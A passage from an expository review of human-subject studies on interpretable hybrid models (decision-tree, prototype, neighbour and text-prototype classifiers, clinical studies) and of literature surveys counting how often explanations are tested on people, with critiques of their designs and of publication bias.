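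The tree's path also reveals part of the prediction, which heat maps don't. Someone who sees "animal, mammal" beside a photograph of a ship knows that the model is wrong, even without knowing how it reached that answer. The comparison therefore mixes the value of the tree's explanation with the value of knowing roughly what the model predicted. This advantage was limited, because about 37% of the tree's errors happen at the final step, which the survey hid, so people couldn't spot them.

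A second survey used images so blurred that people could identify only 27.2% of them unaided. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the NBDT with its path and one from the ordinary network with its heat map. Each model was right for 30% of the images, and both were wrong for the rest. People agreed with the NBDT in 52% of responses and with the ordinary network in 28%.

Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. But the two models were equally accurate, so the extra trust in the NBDT was unwarranted. People were right 42.5% of the time, more often than if they had always followed either model, which suggests that they chose between the predictions with some skill. The study had no group that saw both predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether the path helped people choose or they simply checked each prediction against the blurred shape.

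In the third survey, people compared the models' explanations for images on which the models agreed, and said which they trusted more. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's. That figure rose to 73.5% when both models were wrong and people should have trusted neither.

### When measures of the same model disagree

Two other studies tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people and reached quite different conclusions. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested six prototype models on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They showed people pairs of prototypes and asked which ones marked a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car. They also showed people prototypes beside the parts of new images that the model had matched to them, and asked whether the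 two showed the same thing.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people a set of prototypes for everyday objects and asked them to guess which of ten classes it represented.

| What people did | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prototype as a meaningful part | 65.50% | 89.56% | Davoodi and colleagues |
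| Judged the matched parts similar | 40.41% | 34.97% | Davoodi and colleagues |
| Named the class from its prototypes | 98% | 55% | Sinhamahapatra and colleagues |
| Picked the correct species from four | 54.5% | 33.8% | Kim and colleagues |

ProtoTree is far ahead on the first measure but behind on all the others, so a researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that its prototypes are close to ideal.

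The results are compatible because they measure different things. The first question is only about the picture, and the second is about the match. A prototype can be a clear picture of a wing even if the model matches it to a tail in the next photograph. The guessing game also puts ProtoTree at a disadvantage because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes. In one tree, the path to "snowmobile" went through prototypes that looked more like parts of an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. That path could still be a sensible series of decisions, so a score of 55% doesn't prove that the tree is unreadable, but it does mean that a person who looks only at the pictures will often misunderstand what they lead to.

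The second row matters most to someone checking a prediction, because the explanation "this part looks like that prototype" is useful only if the person can see the resemblance. Even for TesNet, the best of the six models, people saw it in only 42.98% of cases, although they accepted 95.18% of its prototypes as meaningful. In the study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, people judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be totally useful on their own for identifying the class.

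Another result appears to favour ProtoPNet strongly. In a test of forward simulation, Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten most active prototypes for an image and asked them to predict the model's answer. The participants were right 96.01% of the time, a score that hardly any other experiment on hybrids has matched.

But each prototype came with a number for its class and a relative confidence. If seven of the ten prototypes had the number 12, a person could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only images for which the ten prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full model. So the 96% shows that people can add up ProtoPNet's evidence once someone has labelled it, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but not that they understand the evidence or could tell when it is wrong. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, people had trouble correcting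 a model even when they could easily predict its output.

The test also shows why the number of parts can be a misleading proxy for interpretability. ProtoPool shares its prototypes among classes and needs only 202 of them for the bird data, compared with 2,000 in ProtoPNet. But its ten most active prototypes reproduced only 12% of its decisions, and the top hundred only 39%, whereas ProtoPNet relies on relatively few prototypes for any one image. People predicted ProtoPool's answers correctly 48.77% of the time, even though the test used only images for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce its decision.

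Davoodi and colleagues also criticise Kim and colleagues' design, arguing that people interpret rating scales differently, that the display hid the model's similarity scores, and that its rectangles often covered more than the matched area. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the matched area more closely and asked people to make simple choices. Most matches still looked wrong to people, so the problem probably lies more in the models than in how Kim and colleagues presented them.

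### Showing similar images

Whole images are easier to compare than small patches. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whole images as explanations with 320 lay participants. Everyone saw an image, the predicted class and the network's confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. Some people also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. All groups judged the same network's predictions on the same images, so differences between the groups reflect the explanations. The training images were a post-hoc explanation, since the network did not use them to predict.

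On ImageNet, which covers mostly familiar things, people who saw neighbours were right 76.08% of the time, compared with 72.44% for people who saw only the prediction and its confidence. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.71% to 57.20%. GradCAM heat maps made little difference on ImageNet (72.58%) and slightly lowered accuracy on dog breeds (60.56%).

Familiarity with the subject probably explains much of this. In one case, the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and anyone could see that the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. When the network confuses two similar breeds of dog, the neighbours look almost the same as the dog in the photograph, and a person who doesn't know the breeds takes the resemblance as confirmation.

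The mix of images also matters. A third of them had been altered to fool the network, and the network misclassified half of the unaltered ones. Nguyen and colleagues then reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often the network is right and wrong in practice. On dogs, people shown neighbours then reached 82.88%, the best result of any group and slightly better than the 81.14% from automatically accepting every prediction above a confidence threshold. So neighbours helped with ordinary photographs of dogs but did harm when someone had tampered with the image, and whether to use them may depend on how likely tampering is.

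The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning specialists on ImageNet. Those shown similar images averaged 76.67%, and those shown heat maps averaged 68.00%. Each group had only five or six people, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that technical knowledge makes heat maps more useful than similar images.

### Classifiers that use the neighbours

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested hybrids that predict from neighbours. The simplest, kNN, finds the 20 training images whose network features are closest to the new image's and predicts their most common class. A second hybrid takes the 50 nearest images, compares them with the new one patch by patch and reranks them using the five best-matching pairs of patches. It then predicts from the new top 20. People saw up to five of the neighbours,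 with the matching patches marked.

The study had 709 participants, with about 60 for each method and dataset. As before, they judged whether predictions were right. Half of the predictions were wrong.

| What people saw | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's prediction, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| kNN with its neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| Patch-matching hybrid, patches hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |
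| Patch-matching hybrid, patches marked | 77.23% | 69.72% |

On the familiar objects in ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. The first two rows are hard to compare with the others, though, because each group judged a different classifier, and some classifiers' mistakes are easier to spot. The last two rows are easier to compare because both groups saw the same kind of neighbours from the same hybrid. Marking the patches raised people's accuracy on birds by four points but made no significant difference on ImageNet.

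The gain came from people catching errors. On birds, they rejected 53.45% of wrong predictions when they saw the marked patches, 41.22% with no explanation and 33.22% when they saw kNN's neighbours. In one case both hybrids mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw only kNN's neighbours accepted the answer, and all three who saw the marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that kNN's neighbours mislead people because the method selects images that look similar overall, whether or not the prediction is right. With marked patches, people can see when a match depends on an uninformative part of the background.

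The marked patches also made people reject more correct predictions. They accepted 85.99% of these, compared with 89.87% without an explanation. Whether the patches help overall depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It was wrong half the time in the experiment, but these classifiers are right about 85% of the time on birds. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, those with marked patches would judge 0.85 × 86.0 + 0.15 × 53.5, or about 81%, of predictions correctly. Those without an explanation would judge about 83% correctly, and anyone who accepted every prediction would score 85%. This is only a rough estimate, because people would probably become less suspicious if they saw fewer errors. But it shows that an explanation can improve scores in an experiment and lower them in ordinary use. The marked patches could still be worth having where a missed error does much more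 harm than a false alarm, as in a cancer clinic.

In a second part of the study, closer to ordinary use, the classifier decided the cases in which it was confident, and people judged the rest. This raised accuracy over the classifier alone by about two points on average on ImageNet, but made almost no difference on birds. The gain did not depend on explanations, since the ordinary network, which gave none, had the best combined score on both datasets (88.63% and 87.45%). That network was also slightly more accurate than some of the hybrids to begin with, so the explanations may not be the reason the hybrids scored lower.

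### Prototypes made of sentences

Text prototypes avoid one difficulty with image prototypes, because people can read them. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) presents ProtoryNet, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. It replaces each sentence in a review with the most similar prototype from a small set of stored sentences. For restaurant reviews, 15 prototypes were enough, including "I love this place" and "Food was terrible". A recurrent network then processes the prototypes in order and makes the prediction.

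Readers can easily spot some of the model's misreadings. It matched "Food was ok but not good" to "Food was terrible", and when a reviewer said a restaurant was pricey but worth it, the model matched the remark to a complaint about poor service. The last stage, a recurrent network, is harder to follow. When Hong and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree that used the sentences' positive or negative scores, accuracy on restaurant reviews fell from 96.2% to 92.3%. The list of sentences therefore leaves out much of what the model does with the sequence.

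An experiment with 111 people, 42 of whom had no technical background, compared ProtoryNet with ProSeNet, an older hybrid whose prototypes are whole documents. In the first task, people chose the best prototype for a text from a few options, and they agreed with ProtoryNet's choice significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. Technical knowledge made no significant difference. In the second task, people tried to find the badly matched prototype that had caused each of three wrong predictions. Technical users did this better with ProtoryNet, but the improvement was not significant for the others.

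Finding the cause of an error is closer to what a user needs to do than rating an explanation, so the second task is one of the better tests of a hybrid. But participants already knew that the predictions were wrong, and the researchers had decided among themselves which prototype was at fault. The experiment also compared one hybrid with another, so it supports short prototypes over long ones but does not show whether either kind is more useful than highlighted words in an ordinary network. The result may not carry over to hybrids built from large language models, where a person may have to check a whole program or a page of citations.

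### Doctors

Most participants in these studies knew little about birds or dog breeds. Doctors might do better, since they know which similarities are relevant. Barnett and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *NEJM AI* study with a prototype model for EEG recordings, which show electrical activity in the brain. The model compares a recording from an intensive-care patient with stored recordings and assigns it to one of six types, including seizures. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the model's help. With it, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved.

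This is a large gain on a realistic task with suitable users, and it is much stronger evidence of practical value than a rating or a guessing game. However, the assistance included the model's prediction as well as the similar recordings. Readers who were right less than half the time could have improved just by copying a good prediction. A third condition, in which the same readers see only the prediction, would separate the two effects. If they scored 60%, the similar recordings would account for 11 of the 24 points. If they scored 71%, the recordings would have added nothing to accuracy, although they might still help doctors to trust the model or learn from it.

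Chanda and colleagues tested explanations with dermatologists in a 2024 study of skin cancer, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Much like a concept bottleneck, their network identifies features that dermatologists look for, and it marks where it found them. More than 100 dermatologists diagnosed images first unaided, then with the system's diagnosis alone, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Seeing the system's diagnosis made them more accurate. Adding the explanation raised their confidence and their trust in the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

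## What reviews of the research have counted

The experiment with dermatologists separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the diagnosis it came with. Several groups have searched the literature to find out how common such tests are and what researchers claim about their systems, recording the same facts about every paper they found.

The newest of these reviews, *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), covers symbolic methods for explaining or constraining neural networks. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) covers hybrids that process language. Colelough and Regli (2025) sorted neurosymbolic papers by topic. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers explainable AI of every kind.

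| Review | Sample | What the reviewers recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan and colleagues | 273 studies, from 49,836 records | When symbols enter the system | 79 after training, 71 during training, 123 as part of the prediction |
| Hamilton and colleagues | 59 studies, from 21,462 search results | Which of five goals each paper reports meeting | 20 report interpretability |
| Colelough and Regli | 158 papers, from 1,428 | Research topic | 44 on explainability and trustworthiness |
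| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers | Whether researchers tested the explanations on people | 128 did |

Only Suh and colleagues counted tests with people.

### From 50,000 records to 273 studies

Stan and colleagues searched four databases for papers in English from January 2017 to June 2025. Each paper had to contain a symbolic term such as "rule" or "logic", a neural term such as "deep learning", and a term such as "explainable". They then narrowed the results.

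1. Removing duplicates left 30,117 records.
2. Keeping only highly ranked journals and conferences left 3,749.
3. A program sorted these into 58 topics and picked 535 papers, favouring those that were typical of their topic but not too similar to others in it.
4. Reading the full papers left 262 that met the criteria.
5. Peer reviewers suggested 11 more.

They classed a study as extraction if it describes a trained network with rules, a tree or something similar without changing the network, as TREPAN does. In injection, symbolic knowledge shapes the training, as in the semantic loss. In a hybrid, symbolic reasoning is part of the computation that produces the prediction. They counted 37 extraction studies from 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. Over the same periods, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69. Researchers seem to be moving from explaining trained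 networks to using symbols in the training or the model itself.

Stan and colleagues' review of 273 studies reports that hybrids often match ordinary networks on artificial tests, such as reasoning about simple pictures, while some lose a few points of accuracy on real data. "A few points" summarizes their reading of the studies, because they did not average the accuracy figures. They suggest that people in high-stakes work might accept a model that is 1–2% less accurate.

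A small loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how much readability the designers gave up to keep the loss small. Li and colleagues point out that many tree hybrids stay accurate because the tree receives features computed by a network, which usually have no names.

Stan and colleagues list benefits including traceable reasoning, learning from less data, easier debugging and records that auditors can check. Most of the evidence for readability concerns the form of the explanation. In their table of healthcare systems, for instance, the entry for an emergency-diagnosis model reads "Transparent triage logic consistent with expert criteria". None of the four entries gives a measured effect on a clinician's decisions.

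Some entries also give methods too much credit. One says the semantic loss "enforced" logical properties during training, although Xu and colleagues' own network often still broke its rule. Elsewhere, Stan and colleagues do warn that penalties like this loss reduce violations without ruling them out. They also caution that symbolic form alone doesn't guarantee interpretability, and cite experiments in which how a logical statement was written affected how well people understood it.

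They conclude that researchers evaluate these systems in very different ways and seldom involve people, but they don't give a count of either. They may have found few evaluations with people partly because their list of 37 conferences doesn't include CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where many experiments with users appear. They repeated the analysis without the filter on journals and conferences and report that their qualitative conclusions stayed the same.

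### Goals that researchers say they met

Hamilton and colleagues asked whether hybrids for language had achieved five goals: reasoning, interpretability, learning from less data, coping with unfamiliar data and transferring to new subjects. They recorded whether each study met each goal "as reported by the authors".

By this rule, 34 of the 59 studies achieved reasoning, 20 achieved interpretability, and 12 achieved none of the five goals. Interpretability was more common among the 27 studies that applied explicit rules or logic during or after training, about 48% of which mentioned it. This could mean that explicit rules make a model easier to read, or only that they make its designers more likely to call it readable.

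The figure of 20 could be too high or too low. Researchers may call a model interpretable because a diagram of it contains logical rules, even if nobody outside their group has tried to follow them. Others may describe a readable model without mentioning readability because they were trying to improve accuracy. Hamilton and colleagues stress that they are not judging individual studies. They answer the question in their title with "we are not there yet" and consider the results too few and too varied for definite conclusions.

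Deciding which papers to include was difficult because the abstracts often didn't make clear whether the neural and symbolic parts worked together. When two of the researchers independently screened a sample of abstracts, their agreement score was 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Colelough and Regli counted papers by topic, not by what they achieved. They screened 1,428 papers down to 392, kept the 167 with public code and classified 158. Of these, 44 (28%) dealt with explainability and trustworthiness, which they describe as a gap in the field. Requiring public code favours work that others can check, but it removed more than half of the 392 papers.

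Interpretability looks much more prominent when a review covers only papers about trust. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, by Michel-Deletie and Sarker, reviewed papers from 2021 and 2022 that aimed at privacy, fairness, safety or interpretability, and all but two focused on interpretability. So most researchers who build neurosymbolic systems to be trustworthy are trying to make them interpretable, but many others build such systems for different reasons.

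### How many papers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI, including about 4,400 preprints. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". This left 253 papers, of which 16 were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237, giving it a 1 if the researchers had tested their method on people and a 0 if they hadn't.

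In total, 128 papers scored one and 109 scored zero. Some scored zero because their authors thought the method was explainable by design and didn't need a test. In others, the researchers had trained a model on human data or compared its output with human labels, neither of which shows whether a person understands the explanation.

The paper's title is based on a figure of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. This is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues didn't check the roughly 18,000 papers that didn't match their search phrases. Those phrases consist of words such as "human" or "user" followed by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". They don't include "user study" or "participants", so the search would have missed abstracts that used only those terms. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true figure were ten times higher, only 7% of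 papers would include tests of their explanations on people.

Smaller surveys that they cite found that the share of papers with user tests varied widely. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated the method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Another survey found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and a third found none in 23 workshop papers. These samples differ in subject and date, but they suggest that the share of papers with user tests is well above 1% in some areas, though still a minority.

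Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Students often took the place of the doctors, pilots or security specialists the systems were meant for.

### A test is not a success

These counts measure how often researchers make or test a claim, not whether it is true. A score of 1 from Suh and colleagues means a test took place, whatever the outcome. The dermatologist study would get a 1, although its explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. A score of 0 leaves the question open, since people may understand a model that nobody has tested on them.

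Results from the papers that tested their claims can't be assumed to hold for the rest. Suppose 100 papers claim that a hybrid is interpretable, 10 of them test this with people, and 8 of those tests succeed. If the other 90 were tested too, their success rate could be much lower than 80%, because researchers may be more willing to run an experiment when they expect it to succeed.

A review could get closer to an answer by combining the measured effects of many experiments, as Vaccaro and colleagues did for displays of confidence. Such a review of hybrids would need many experiments that isolate the effect of the explanation, but few do.

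### Missing failures and researchers' own tests

Reviews can count only published results, and researchers may not publish disappointing ones. All 59 studies in Hamilton and colleagues' sample reported performance equal to or better than their benchmarks, which looks suspicious. Even if every new hybrid had an independent 95% chance of doing that well, all 59 would succeed only about 5% of the time. Some failures probably went unpublished, or the designers chose benchmarks that suited their systems. Nearly every study used a different dataset, which would make such a choice easy. More than 80% of the studies also left out the code or details of the computing setup, so their results would be hard to check.

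Publication bias can also affect experiments on interpretability. Suppose 200 groups test explanations that have no effect. At the usual statistical threshold, about five groups will find a significant benefit by chance. If only those five publish, every published result will show a benefit.

Researchers who test their own methods also choose the task, the participants and the comparison. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared a new explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Other studies simply asked people whether they found the method explainable. Many papers didn't disclose how the participants were connected to the researchers, so readers can't tell whether participants were rating a colleague's work.

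The experiments on hybrids are consistent with this concern, though they don't prove it. The neural-backed decision tree, ProtoConcepts and ProtoryNet all showed an advantage in tests run by their own designers. Kim and colleagues tested methods designed by others and got much less encouraging results, but they also used different tasks.

### No common unit

Reviewers couldn't easily rank the families of hybrid even if every paper reported a careful test, because the tests measure different things. Stan and colleagues recommend measuring the fidelity and size of extracted rules, counting violations when a model is trained with rules, and checking that a hybrid's reasoning trace is valid and covers the whole decision. Researchers who work on Bayesian models measure how well stated confidence matches accuracy, and those who work on prototypes may count the prototypes. None of these measures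 converts into another, a difficulty that Doshi-Velez and Kim raised about features and prototypes.

Tasks for people come closer to a common unit, because anyone can try to predict a model's answer, whatever form the explanation takes. The scores still need adjusting for guessing:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share correct} - \text{share expected from guessing}}{1 - \text{share expected from guessing}}.$$

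People who saw ProtoConcepts explanations chose correctly between two species 62.1% of the time, while people who saw ProtoPNet explanations chose correctly among four species 54.5% of the time. Adjusting for guessing reverses the order, with scores of 0.24 for ProtoConcepts and 0.39 for ProtoPNet. The adjusted comparison still isn't fair, because the species in the ProtoConcepts test were harder to tell apart. A fair ranking would need the same images, choices and kinds of participant for every model.

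### Families that the searches missed

The reviews cover rules, trees and logic much better than the other families. Stan and colleagues did not search for "Bayesian", "prototype", "nearest neighbour" or "kernel". Their search found ProtoTree, but it would have missed a prototype model whose paper didn't mention trees, rules or another of their symbolic search terms. Stan and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can overlook even central work, and give Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks as an example.

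The reviews by Hamilton and colleagues and by Colelough and Regli covered only hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, and Suh and colleagues didn't separate the papers they reviewed by type of model. So none of these reviews shows how often researchers test Bayesian or kernel hybrids on people. The closest figure comes from Hoyle and colleagues, who found no such tests in 40 papers on neural topic models.

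The reviews cover few hybrids built from large language models because most are too new. Hamilton and colleagues published their review in 2022, and Stan and colleagues' search ended in June 2025, before Steerling-8B and the 2026 experiments in which language models translated problems into Lean.
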